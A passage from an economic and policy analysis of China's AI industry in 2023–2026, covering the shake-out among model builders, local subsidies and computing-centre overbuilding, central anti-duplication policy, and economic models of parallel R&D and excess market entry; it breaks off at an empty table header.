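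Moonshot had its breakthrough on 16 July 2026 with Kimi K3, then the largest open model ever released. Moonshot promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5, and one independent ranking put K3 first in the world. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Gordon (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Zhipu's shares fell 40 percent in two days. Zhipu had been the favourite a month earlier, after releasing GLM-5.2.

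Investors who had grown wary of foundation models now wanted to buy more of Moonshot than it had planned to sell. The company sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars, reports that Moonshot was already seeking another round at $50 billion before a listing in Hong Kong, possibly in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, points out that open models were still losing money. The new investors were betting on future profits, much as investors had in 2023, but with far better evidence that the company could build a leading model.

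K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. A million tokens of output cost $15, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though Fable cost $50. The price war had been hardest on companies whose models were not clearly better than their rivals'. By mid-2026, a Chinese start-up with a clearly better model could charge 17 times as much as a domestic rival and still attract customers.

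### Who was still training leading models in late 2026

Moonshot followed K3 in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training, so Moonshot did not pay for a new foundation model. In third-party tests, K3.1 Pro overtook models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A month later, closed models were 93 days ahead, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

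DeepSeek no longer led the Chinese field. It previewed V4 in April 2026 and released the official V4 Pro on 13 August, hoping to regain ground on domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). It was also hiring, adding computing power and raising money. DeepSeek (2026) lists two V4.1 models from September and October.

The table shows some of the general models that Chinese developers released in 2026.

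| Developer | Kind of company | Model | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Start-up, one of the six tigers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October |
| Zhipu | Listed start-up, one of the six tigers | GLM-5.3 | August |
| StepFun | Start-up, one of the six tigers | Step 5 Preview | September |
| DeepSeek | Start-up attached to a hedge fund | V4.1-Flash-1017 | October |
| Xiaomi | Phone and car maker | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By October |
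| Meituan | Delivery company | LongCat-2.0 | By July |
| China Telecom | State-owned phone company | Xing4.1-Preview | December |

At least ten Chinese companies were still competing, including MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance, which launched models around the Lunar New Year. Tencent was an eleventh, since one of its models was among the ten most used in mid-July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Chinese companies made six of those ten, including the top five.

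There are fewer model builders than in 2023, but still many more than Lee's three survivors. New entrants included Xiaomi and Meituan, which make their money from phones and food deliveries respectively, and both had leading models by 2026. One analyst told Gordon that Meituan's training of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips would have been inconceivable in 2022. If companies with more money replace those that give up, the number of builders may hardly change.

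The quality of the leading developers changed more than their number. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), gives a timeline of the most important open models. None of the four models from 2023, the year of the "hundred models", is Chinese. Nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and they come from five companies. The list reflects one researcher's judgement, and some Chinese developers kept their early models closed, but the selection is unlikely to explain so complete a change.

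### Why builders left

Most of the damage to the model builders came from the combination of low prices and high training costs. Suppose a company spends 86 million yuan on a training run, the reported price of a month on a thousand chips, and then sells access at ByteDance's price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens. If running the model costs 0.6 yuan per million tokens, the company keeps 0.2 yuan and has to sell 430 trillion tokens to recover the training cost.

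Demand in China grew 1,400-fold between early 2024 and March 2026. A company that served every customer in the country would have needed almost twelve years to sell 430 trillion tokens at the early 2024 rate, but about three days at the March 2026 rate. No company has every customer, and training a leading model cost far more by March 2026.

This probably explains why retreating seemed sensible around the end of 2024 and holding on came to seem so only later. Lee's rule about hundreds of millions of users was reasonable when people mainly used models to chat. It proved too strict once programmers began running agents, which use many times more tokens per task. Zhipu and Moonshot could then earn money from a much smaller number of heavy users.

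A price cut makes a weaker model less profitable, but a better free model removes the reason to develop it. A company can also stop developing its own models more easily when it can build on a free one instead. Developers could already download open models in 2023, but R1 was strong enough for 01.AI to build its business on it.

Staff also moved to the larger builders. 01.AI's head of pre-training left for ByteDance. Four months later, Alibaba, which was looking to replace several people it had lost, made offers to the rest of the team. A start-up depends on a few dozen people who know how to run a large training job. When some of them leave, the next run becomes riskier and harder to sell to investors, which gives the others a reason to leave too.

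Investors' withdrawal is harder to document. According to TechNode (2025), Lee saw investors in both China and the United States moving from costly foundation models to applications. Private investors' small share of Zhipu's last round before its listing fits that account, but Lee was explaining his own retreat at the time. By July 2026 investors were competing to fund Moonshot, so they had probably become more selective about foundation models without giving up on them altogether.

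### Fewer builders and more registered models

Light Years Beyond stopped existing as an independent company. 01.AI stopped training very large models but went on selling AI, and Baichuan kept training models, but for a narrower purpose. Counting all three as failures would exaggerate the shake-out, though it would also be misleading to count 01.AI as a survivor, since it no longer competes with DeepSeek.

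The same distinction explains how the number of registered models kept growing while companies stopped training foundation models. If five companies each train a general model and open one public chatbot, the regulator lists five services. Suppose that the next year, three of the five stop training, and each builds three new services, such as tools for lawyers, teachers and game players, by fine-tuning an open model from one of the other two. The list then has 14 services, but only two companies still train foundation models.

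The companies that stopped training had engineers and customers, and free models made each new service cheap to build, so their retreat may have sped up the growth in filings. An estimate cited earlier found that only about a tenth of the 144 companies that registered models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. That would mean about 14 serious builders, close to the eleven named above, even though the regulator had 1,245 services on its list by the end of October 2026.

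### The part governments played

In both cases where a larger firm took over a start-up's team, the companies and their investors arranged the deal. Meituan bought Light Years Beyond from its shareholders within five months of its launch. Alibaba, an investor in 01.AI and its partner, took in staff from the start-up, which changed course less than two years after its founding. A state-owned computing centre can run at a loss for longer than that without anyone deciding to close it.

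Governments had more influence on which companies stayed. Two of the four tigers that still build general models, Zhipu and StepFun, had financial backing from cities, but that may not be why they survived. The cities may have picked companies that were already strong, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan found other ways to pay for leading models.

City support could also have delayed a sensible merger, at Zhipu or elsewhere, but this is hard to establish from the outside because a merger that never happened leaves no record unless someone involved talks about the negotiations.

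Local subsidies may also have shaped the market indirectly. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan, competition lawyers at Nankai University, argue that differing rates and rules that favour local companies can split the national market into regional ones. A model company might then keep a small group of customers in its own city even though a better model is available elsewhere. This protection is probably weak for businesses that sell online nationwide, since even a half-price voucher does little to attract customers to a model they don't want.

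### Too many sellers and too few suppliers

Chen and Dong wrote in the spring of 2025, just after R1's release, that the Chinese market suffered from both low-level competition and structural monopoly. The two can coexist because they occur at different levels of the industry.

Low-level competition is worst among applications. Many companies offer much the same customer-service bots and ad-writing tools, and the underlying models differ little on basic tasks because their developers use similar designs and training methods. A few companies control most of the chips, data and skilled staff that the others need. According to Chen and Dong, leading suppliers such as Nvidia hold nearly 90 percent of the world market for AI chips. Newcomers usually rent computing power from large cloud companies, some of which sell competing models.

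Thirty start-ups could sell nearly identical chatbots to hospitals and compete until none of them makes a profit, while all paying the same two or three cloud companies. Competition among the start-ups does not prevent those cloud companies from charging high prices.

The lawyers also worry that a company could give away its model to attract developers, then close it once those developers depend on it. For models, this danger was smaller at the end of 2026 than they feared, because a developer who lost access to one company's new models could switch to several others. Their concern about chips and cloud computing has proved more justified.

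Their most practical point is about mergers. Chinese companies have to notify the authorities of a merger only if their turnover is high enough, and a developer that gives its models away may have very little. Hiring a team can also concentrate an industry, as a merger does. Britain's competition authority investigated Microsoft for hiring the core staff of the American start-up Inflection AI. 01.AI's move into Alibaba's laboratory was a similar case, and the start-up had earned little more than 100 million yuan the year before. A turnover test is likely to miss such deals, even though they remove a model builder from the market just as a bankruptcy would.

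## The central government's attempts to stop provinces copying each other

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local officials kept proposing the same few kinds of project: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. The *People's Daily* put the question on its front page. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked his remarks to worries about falling prices at home and trade disputes abroad.

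Xi was speaking in Beijing at the Central Urban Work Conference, the Party's first in ten years. *Qiushi* (2026), the Party's main theoretical journal, published his speech the following January. In it he tells cities to build on their own resources, develop along different lines and avoid "homogeneous competition". He also says that "land finance", local governments' reliance on land sales for revenue, will be difficult to sustain. Losing that revenue gives cities even more reason to pursue new industries, including those their neighbours are pursuing.

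The remark about AI was part of a wider campaign against involution. Premier Li Qiang had recently criticised "disorderly competition" among electric car makers, and a central Party commission had called for an end to duplicate local investment, according to Chinascope's *Xi Jinping Unusually Criticized Local Governments for Over-Focusing on "New Energy" and AI*. Analysts it cites blame the rush partly on Xi's call for "new productive forces", his term for growth based on advanced technology.

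Xi returned to the subject on 20 January 2026, when he told ministers at the Central Party School that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". In the same speech, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), he called AI "epoch-making" and demanded faster progress in Chinese technology. A provincial governor could have cited the speech to justify either starting a new AI project or rejecting one.

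### The instruments and their penalties

The central government has several ways to act on such warnings. Few of them threaten an official personally.

| Instrument | What it rules out | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre plan, July 2024 | New large centres in cities whose racks are less than half full | NDRC, industry ministry, energy and data administrations | In practice, refusal of the project |
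| Fair-competition rules, August 2024 | Selective subsidies and tax breaks; obstacles to companies that want to leave | Market regulators at each level | Correction; a summons; discipline in serious cases |
| NDRC review of computing projects, 2025 | Local government involvement in small projects; projects without enough customers | NDRC | Refusal of the project |
| NDRC warning, August 2025 | "Disorderly competition" and following the crowd, both undefined | NDRC | None announced |
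| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Nothing specific | NDRC, as coordinator | None |
| Lists for subsidies and investment attraction, 2026 | Certain tax refunds, rewards and recruitment methods | Finance ministry, for subsidies | None reported |

### A warning and a promise of vouchers

The NDRC gave its warning at a press briefing on 29 August 2025, where Zhang Kailin, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach". Provinces were to develop AI according to their own strengths and complement one another. Fortune, which carried a Bloomberg report of the briefing, noted that the agency had not specified which part of the AI industry needed restraint. Officials therefore could not tell whether the warning applied to computing centres, language models or robot subsidies.

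Zhang wanted provinces to stop copying one another, but at the same briefing his commission said it would keep issuing AI vouchers, the subsidy they had copied most. The vouchers are meant to lower companies' computing and research costs. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reports that the commission also planned to try out consumer subsidies for AI products.

The two policies are partly compatible. Vouchers that companies can spend anywhere in China may reduce waste by filling idle computing centres. But many cities give vouchers only to companies registered locally, so more voucher funding gives these cities more money to compete for companies unless the central government also bans the local conditions.

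### What AI Plus asks of every province

Three days before the briefing, the central government had published its national plan for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is addressed to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and province-level cities. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and foreign cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

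These are national targets for using AI, and they do not require a province to train a model or build a computing centre. If every province used the same three models in its hospitals and factories, China could meet the targets with very little duplicate construction. The plan also calls for a better national layout of computing centres and better risk controls on state investment in AI.

In the plan's final paragraphs, however, the State Council tells regions to adapt it to local conditions and then calls for wider adoption of successful local practices. Copying is a normal method of government in China, where officials try a policy in one place and others take it up if it seems to work. The plan gives no test for distinguishing this useful copying from the kind Zhang warned about.

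The national targets also make caution harder to defend, because a governor can cite them and their deadlines to justify starting an AI programme. A governor who leaves AI to other provinces can cite only "local conditions", and superiors may disagree about what those are.

### Rules against selective subsidies

The *公平竞争审查条例* (Fair Competition Review Regulations), in force since 1 August 2024, are much more precise. Any public body that drafts a policy affecting businesses must check the draft for 19 kinds of forbidden content. A local government may not give particular companies tax breaks or selective financial rewards unless a law or the State Council allows it. It also may not force outside companies to open local branches or stop local ones from leaving. According to 赵's *《公平竞争审查条例》将于8月施行 为保障公平竞争作出制度安排*, an official explained that some places had obstructed companies that wanted to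 move.

Cities often make their promises in private contracts instead of published policies. The market regulator's detailed measures, the *公平竞争审查条例实施办法* (2025), extend fair competition review to efforts to attract investment, including agreements and memoranda with companies.

The rules forbid selective rewards, such as a city offering one named AI company 10 million yuan to move there. An offer to pay 30 percent of the compute bill of any company that meets published conditions is easier to defend because it doesn't favor a particular company. If a regulator still objected, the city could invoke an exemption for policies that promote scientific and technological progress. It would have to show that no alternative would harm competition less, and set an end date or a condition for ending the scheme.

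Some voucher conditions look more vulnerable. In 2024 the city of Beijing asked voucher recipients to promise to stay for five years. This comes close to obstructing companies from leaving, although they accept the condition in return for money. A voucher that works only on one local platform may break the ban on making buyers use a designated supplier.

Each government department reviews its own draft policies. When a city government issues a policy, the city's market regulator reviews it together with the office that wrote it, so the mayor's own administration reviews the mayor's subsidies. Anyone may report a violation, and regulators make spot checks. If an office ignores an order to correct a policy, the regulator one level up may summon its head for a talk. Disciplinary punishment is possible only when an office has skipped the required review and caused serious harm.

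*Economic Daily* (2026) reported that in the first half of 2026, regulators had more than 3,500 offending documents withdrawn or changed, held 51 talks with government departments and opened 45 cases over the abuse of administrative power. In Hunan province, officials checked more than 3,000 existing policies and had 205 corrected. These figures cover every industry, from water meters to construction bids, so they show that the rules are being enforced to some extent, but not that AI subsidies have become rarer.

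Courts can also work against the ban. In *招商引资协议中税收优惠条款的效力*, Huang Wei (2024) examined 17 published lawsuits since 2016 over rewards that local governments had linked to a company's taxes. Courts upheld the agreement and made the government pay in ten cases, found it invalid in six, and sent one back for retrial. The sample is small and the rulings applied older law, but they explain why cancelling a subsidy can take years. A company that moved because of a promise has a reasonable claim to the money, even if the city should not have made the offer.

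### The slow arrival of common standards

On 1 August 2025, the NDRC promised to set one national standard for investment attraction that would clearly state what was encouraged and what was prohibited (Caixin, *China Acts to Stamp Out 'Involution' and Unfair Competition*, 2025). At a briefing four weeks later, its spokesperson again listed regulating local investment promotion among the tasks for the rest of the year (Zhu, *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*).

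The list took longer than that. In June 2026 the commerce ministry, the NDRC and the finance ministry were still calling for faster work on it in their *利用外资固稳促优行动方案*, a plan to attract foreign investment. They also confirmed that provinces could support foreign projects within the rules. The ministries wanted less bidding among provinces without losing foreign investors, who had become harder to attract.

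On 21 August the finance ministry confirmed that a national "negative list" for local subsidies was in place. Local governments may no longer tie rewards to a company's output, revenue or invoices, according to Huxiu's *16万家企业"迁回"之后，地方政府拿什么抢项目？* (2026). The ban on invoice-based rewards is probably aimed at companies that book their sales in a town where they do no work. Cities may be able to keep compute vouchers, since these depend on invoices for what a company buys, not what it sells.

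By early December there were three lists: one of typical acts that obstruct the national market, one of banned tax refunds and subsidies, and one of what local governments may and may not do to attract investment. China Central Television (2026) presented them as a common standard for government conduct. It is too early to know how they will affect AI subsidies.

A parallel clean-up of tax incentives had already led local governments to scrap or change 833 documents and contract clauses, and nearly 160,000 companies to move their registration back to where they really operated. Huxiu points out that many of these companies had changed only the address at which they paid tax, without moving any equipment.

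Subsidies can also change investment decisions, which is why cities are reluctant to give them up. In Huxiu's example, a factory costs 5 billion yuan, earns 700 million a year after tax for ten years and is then worth 1 billion, an annual return of about 8.6 percent. A subsidy of 250 million yuan, paid over the first three years, raises the return to about 9.6 percent. If the company requires 9 percent, the city gets the factory for a twentieth of what it costs to build. But when two cities make the same offer, the company takes the money and chooses between them on other grounds, as it would have without the subsidies.

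Huxiu expects local spending to shift towards shared infrastructure, testing facilities and government investment funds. These funds are less wasteful if their investments are well chosen, but cities can still use them to compete. The funds that invested in Zhipu bought shares at the same price as private investors, so a rule against selective subsidies may not cover those investments. Central policy has limited new funds at county level, where officials are least likely to have the expertise to judge an AI company.

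### Approval limits on computing centres

The central government tried to restrain data centre construction well before Xi's question. The *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* of July 2024 directed new large centres to the national computing hubs. Under the plan, a city that had a data centre more than a year old and had filled less than half its racks should "in principle" plan no more large ones. That wording allows exceptions, and the share of racks filled is a poor measure of actual use.

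In 2025 the NDRC went further by reviewing the whole sector, tightening scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barring local governments from taking part in small computing projects (Reuters, 2025). New projects had to meet a minimum rate of use and have an agreement with a buyer for their computing power, but Reuters' source did not give the thresholds. A purchase agreement is probably the better test, because it makes someone commit money before construction starts, though a state-owned buyer might sign one to please the local government.

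Reuters also found in government procurement documents that state investment in the centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and had reached 12.4 billion by late July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. Spending had slowed only slightly, if at all. Local governments and companies had cancelled more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The NDRC cannot have prompted all of those cancellations, because the 18 months began more than a year before its March deadline. Some owners had evidently decided for themselves that they would lose money.

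By the spring of 2026, *Liaowang* had found some local governments getting round the limits. Some had a private firm lead a project, and others had a state-owned company buy servers without formally building a centre. The manager who explained the second method said it avoided "window guidance" (窗口指导), instructions that regulators give informally instead of publishing as rules. Regulators can change such instructions quickly, but people outside the approval process cannot easily check who has followed them.

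Both methods work because the limits apply only to a kind of owner or a kind of building. A city that buys 200 servers adds the same computing power whether it puts them in a rented hall or a new centre. A limit on the total number of publicly financed chips in a city would be harder to avoid, but the central government would need to know about every server that a local state company buys. The officials *Liaowang* interviewed were still asking for regular national monitoring of how much compute was in use.

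### The provincial plans of 2026

Provinces had time to respond to Xi's question before they adopted their plans for 2026 to 2030. *People's Daily*'s *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of artificial intelligence in the outlines of the 31 plans, an average of about 45 each.

| Aim in the provincial plan | Provinces out of 31 | Share |
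|---|---|---|
| Build high-quality datasets | 27 | 87% |
| Strengthen or improve computing infrastructure | 23 | 74% |
| Develop models and algorithms | 17 | 55% |
| Support general-purpose large models | 9 | 29% |

Read as an answer to Xi, the table suggests that most provinces still thought they should develop computing power. But it measures intentions, some of which are harmless. A province can "improve" its computing infrastructure by connecting centres it already has. Datasets also overlap less than models do. Ningxia plans one for its wine industry, while Fujian wants data on maritime affairs, so little would be wasted if both provinces succeeded.

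The nine that support general-purpose models are the more informative group, because by mid-2026 a new general model from a province would have had to offer something different to avoid being a duplicate. They include Guangdong, which is home to Tencent and Huawei, but also Anhui and Jiangsu. The plans do not show how much money the provinces will spend, and support could mean only helping a company that is already there.

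Without the same count for the previous plans, we cannot tell whether the warnings reduced the numbers. Eight provinces are not listed among those strengthening their computing infrastructure. They may have listened to Xi or may never have intended to build much.

### The government's account of local specialisation

Officials deny that these plans amount to copying. Xiao Hongwei, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, told Xinhua that regions were using their different strengths in complementary ways. The evidence for this is good in hardware, where Anhui and Hubei have industries that another province cannot quickly copy with a subsidy. Anhui has a large memory-chip maker, ChangXin, and another chip company whose newest expansion will cost 35.5 billion yuan. Hubei has a long-established industry in optical equipment, which AI data centres need.

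Local differences also matter for computing centres. Huxiu calculates that lowering the price of power by 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save an AI computing centre 736 million yuan over ten years, almost three times the subsidy package in its factory example. This implies a centre that draws about 84 megawatts around the clock, so a small municipal one would save far less. Inner Mongolia, which has cheap wind power and a fast connection to Beijing, had attracted 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies by mid-2026, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

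The account is weaker elsewhere. Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou all specialise in cheap clean power for computing centres. Henan also wants to become a "computing power hub", building on its history as a railway centre. It plans to use AI in tourism too, while Lichuan, in neighbouring Hubei, is developing its own AI model for tourism. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim to be globally competitive in AI technology, industry and applications. Their shared goal may be sensible, since each has enough companies and engineers to support it.

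Officials who have already decided to build a computing centre or a model can almost always find a "local strength" to justify it, such as cheap power, cool weather, a port or a large number of tourists. Claims of specialisation would be more convincing if provinces also gave up some projects. The two newspapers give examples only of provinces adding industries, and none of a province closing its computing centre to use a neighbour's.

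Chengdu is a better example of coordination, though only within one city. Its districts used to hide information about potential investors from one another, so companies often ended up in places that did not suit them. According to China Central Television, the city now has a system for referring each project to the district that suits it best. This can work because Chengdu's leaders have authority over all the districts and can divide the credit among them. Neighbouring cities in different provinces have no shared authority above them except the central government.

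### Changing the score

Superiors who decide promotions can change what they reward officials for. In December 2013, for example, the Party told local authorities to stop ranking places by GDP growth. The two mayors in the earlier example would even welcome a rule that barred them both from building, since each would be better off.

Some local officials seem to want such a rule. *Liaowang*'s interviewees in the Yangtze delta asked for national guidance on whether vouchers were needed and how to standardise them. A city cannot easily stop its subsidies while its neighbours raise theirs, so its officials might welcome a decision by the central government to stop them everywhere.

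Under the fair-competition rules, governments from county level upwards must already count fair-competition reviews when they assess how well officials follow the law and treat businesses. This rewards officials for reviewing policies properly but does not punish them for building a computing centre that a neighbouring city's centre made unnecessary.

One obstacle is that nobody can reliably identify a duplicate in advance. A centre that looked unnecessary in 2024 might have customers by 2026, but if a superior waited for the results, the mayor responsible might have moved on. The mayor's score would also depend on which utilisation figure the superior accepted.

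The central government also benefits from some of the duplication. Fortune reports that at the August 2025 briefing the NDRC promised more support for private companies in the hope of producing more "dark horses", probably meaning unexpected successes like DeepSeek. A strict rule against similar projects might have prevented some of the waste, but it might also have blocked a project that looked like a copy and later succeeded. Leaders who believe they are in a race with the United States may prefer to fund too many attempts rather than too few.

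Local finances are another reason for caution. If Beijing forbids a poor city from recruiting AI companies, it has to accept slower growth there or replace the lost income. Xi's comment on land finance suggests he knows how limited such cities' finances are.

Finally, a new standard has to pass through several levels of government before it reaches the official who signs a contract for servers. Rivalry makes growth targets larger on the way down but does not strengthen calls for restraint. These explanations are partly guesswork, since the leadership does not publish its discussions of promotion, but they help explain its repeated warnings and light penalties.

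### A national computing network

The central government is also trying to take over part of the decision. In the summer of 2025 the industry ministry was working with the three state-owned phone companies on a network that could sell computing power from centres all over China, according to Reuters. Chen Yili, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told a conference that customers would only have to specify how much capacity they needed, and the system would choose the machines.

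By June 2026 the plan had grown much larger. The NDRC was drafting a proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centres and to join the country's scattered facilities into one grid by 2028. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology. The proposed spending is more than four times the combined cost of the 128 projects from early 2025.

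In April 2026 the leadership made the computing network one of six national networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The design has eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. China Daily reported in September that a national platform was gradually connecting the platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions. The national platform's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and 200 suppliers.

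A working network would weaken the best argument for a local centre, which is that companies in the city need computing power nearby. Planners could also see how much spare capacity exists before they approve more. But the mix of chips across centres is still an obstacle, and in 2025 many remote centres missed the 20-millisecond latency target.

The network could also encourage the construction it is meant to restrain. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without regard to demand because they expected the state to buy the capacity. If a national platform promises to find customers for idle machines, a mayor takes less risk by ordering more of them. The network's effect therefore depends largely on whether its operators are allowed to refuse to connect a badly planned centre, or to pay it so little that its owner bears the loss.

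## How much of the duplication was waste

In its warnings, the central government assumes that much of the duplication was wasteful. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, made the same complaint about language models long before Xi Jinping questioned the provinces' plans. At a forum in Shenzhen in November 2023, Li called the repeated development of foundation models "a huge waste of social resources". He said China needed a million applications built on AI rather than a hundred big models.

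### Robin Li's criticism and the replies

According to the South China Morning Post, Li told the forum that China had 238 models in October 2023 but hardly any successful AI applications that the public knew about. He blamed cities as well as companies. *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* quotes him as saying that "even cities" were stocking up on chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. Li expected these models to be too small, and trained on too little data, to handle new tasks well. He wanted industrial policy to reward companies for using models instead of building them.

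Li repeated the charge in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI model glut is a 'significant waste of resources'* quotes him as saying that the competition among more than a hundred models had wasted resources, "particularly computing power". But Colville notes that Li also credited foundation models with letting China catch up with the leaders in AI.

Baidu stood to gain from this argument. If other companies stopped building models and wrote applications instead, they would need someone to supply the models, and Baidu wanted to be that supplier. It had released Ernie 4.0 a month before the Shenzhen speech and charged 59.9 yuan a month for the chatbot. Li told the Shenzhen audience that developers used Ernie more than they used 200 other models combined. Baidu also rents out computing power, so it had reason to dislike the cities' computing centres.

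Others thought China was spending too little. In July 2023 Dai Qionghai, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Cheng that local governments had invested heavily in large language models but that it was "not enough". In the same article, Dowson Tong of Tencent defended having a variety of models. Tencent was selling industry-specific models, and he argued that companies need them because general models learn from public text that contains errors and rumours. The *Global Times* claimed more broadly that hundreds of models would spread AI through the economy.

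Some entrepreneurs accepted that there were too many models but expected competition to select the best. Selection did take place, and by January 2025 Xinmin Weekly (2025) described a field that had regrouped into internet giants, start-ups and older AI companies. But the companies that gave up had already spent their money on chips and salaries. Whether that spending was a reasonable price for finding the winners depends on how many attempts it took and whether anyone could have picked the winners more cheaply.

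### What counts as waste

In economic terms, spending is wasteful if it adds less benefit for society than it costs. The benefit of a tenth chatbot is therefore only what people gain from having ten instead of nine.

A profitable model can be wasteful by this test. Suppose a company spends 86 million yuan training a model, then earns 100 million from it after running costs. Its customers would otherwise have paid a rival the same price for an equally good model. The company makes 14 million yuan, but the rival loses 100 million and the customers gain nothing, so society is 86 million yuan worse off. The loss is the same whether taxpayers or investors paid for the training.

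An unprofitable model may be worth building if other developers learn enough from it. A failed project wasn't necessarily wasteful either, because a sensible investment can fail. A fair judgement of a model or computing centre from 2023 depends on what its builders could have known then.

A voucher for renting chips causes waste when it leads a company to rent them for something worth less than the full rent. If Beijing instead pays 2 million yuan to a company that would have rented the same chips anyway, the subsidy just transfers money from taxpayers to the company's owners, without increasing chip use.

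### Why several attempts can be better than one

The American economist Richard Nelson worked on a similar problem for the US Air Force around 1960. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells his example. The air force wants a new fighter aircraft and can build a prototype of any design for $10 million in 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

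Building two prototypes instead of one cuts the air force's expected spending from $90 million to $88 million and its expected wait from 58 months to 51, because the second prototype raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent. If each month of delay costs another $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

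In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommends parallel projects when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach will work best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The first two conditions held fairly well for Chinese developers in early 2023, who knew that a model like ChatGPT was possible but not how to match it with fewer and worse chips. The third held only for small test models. Training the full model is a large part of the expense, so Nelson's argument supports having many teams test different methods more than it supports many full-size training runs.

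Scherer points out that the air force could also build its prototypes one after another and stop when it finds a good design. With up to three prototypes, this would cost about $80 million on average but take 66 months. This approach becomes more attractive when each team can learn from the previous attempt. After January 2025, Chinese model builders could learn this way by studying DeepSeek's R1 before deciding whether to train their own model. Waiting made less sense in 2023, especially for anyone who believed that China was in a race.

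Planners can also pick the wrong favourites. During the Second World War, the United States began by backing five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Opinions of Chinese AI companies changed just as much, and a planner who had funded only two or three favourites in 2023 might have left out both DeepSeek and Moonshot. The comparison is limited, though, because the Americans were testing five different methods rather than funding five teams to use the same one.

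### Why too many companies enter

Nelson's air force pays for every prototype and can decide when to stop, but nobody decides how many private companies should build language models. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) show that the number can be too high because a newcomer counts all its sales as a gain, even though some are a loss to existing companies. Their result applies when companies pay a set-up cost, charge more than it costs to serve one more customer, and take some sales from one another.

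In one of their examples, identical companies sell the same product and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If the best number of companies for society is *n*\* and the number that enter is *n*, then (*n*\* + 1)³ = (*n* + 1)². When three companies would be best, seven enter, because 4³ and 8² are both 64. When eight would be best, 26 enter. These results account for the lower prices that more competition brings customers.

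The loss is smaller than one might expect from the number of extra companies. With seven companies instead of three, it is about 8 percent of the greatest benefit the market could provide, leaving out set-up costs. With 26 instead of eight, it is about 4 percent.

The amount of waste depends heavily on the set-up cost. As this cost falls towards zero, the number of surplus companies can grow without limit, but the loss to society disappears as long as competition keeps prices close to running costs. A hundred cheap adaptations of Qwen may therefore waste less than one unnecessary foundation model.

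If a new product differs from the existing ones, customers may gain more from it than its maker can collect, so too few companies may enter the market rather than too many. China could therefore have had too many general chatbots in 2023 and too few good models for hospitals.

### A numerical example

Suppose that success, such as a Chinese model as good as the best American one, is worth 100. Each attempt costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success, regardless of whether the others succeed. A second success adds no value.

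The first attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing a result worth 100, so it adds 10 on average. The second is useful only if the first fails, which happens 90 percent of the time, so it adds 9. Each later attempt adds 10 percent less than the one before. The 16th adds 2.06, slightly more than its cost, but the 17th adds 1.85, which is less than its cost, so society does best with 16 attempts.

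A company deciding for itself compares its expected share of the prize with the cost of entering, which is 2. If *n* companies enter, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Because the companies are all alike, each can expect 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ *n*. With 49 companies, each expects 2.03, which covers the cost. A 50th would reduce that to 1.99, so entry stops at 49.

If the government pays 30 percent of the cost, the ordinary rate for compute vouchers in Shanghai's 2025 scheme, each company pays only 1.4. The expected share is 1.41 with 71 companies and 1.39 with 72, so 71 enter.

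| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
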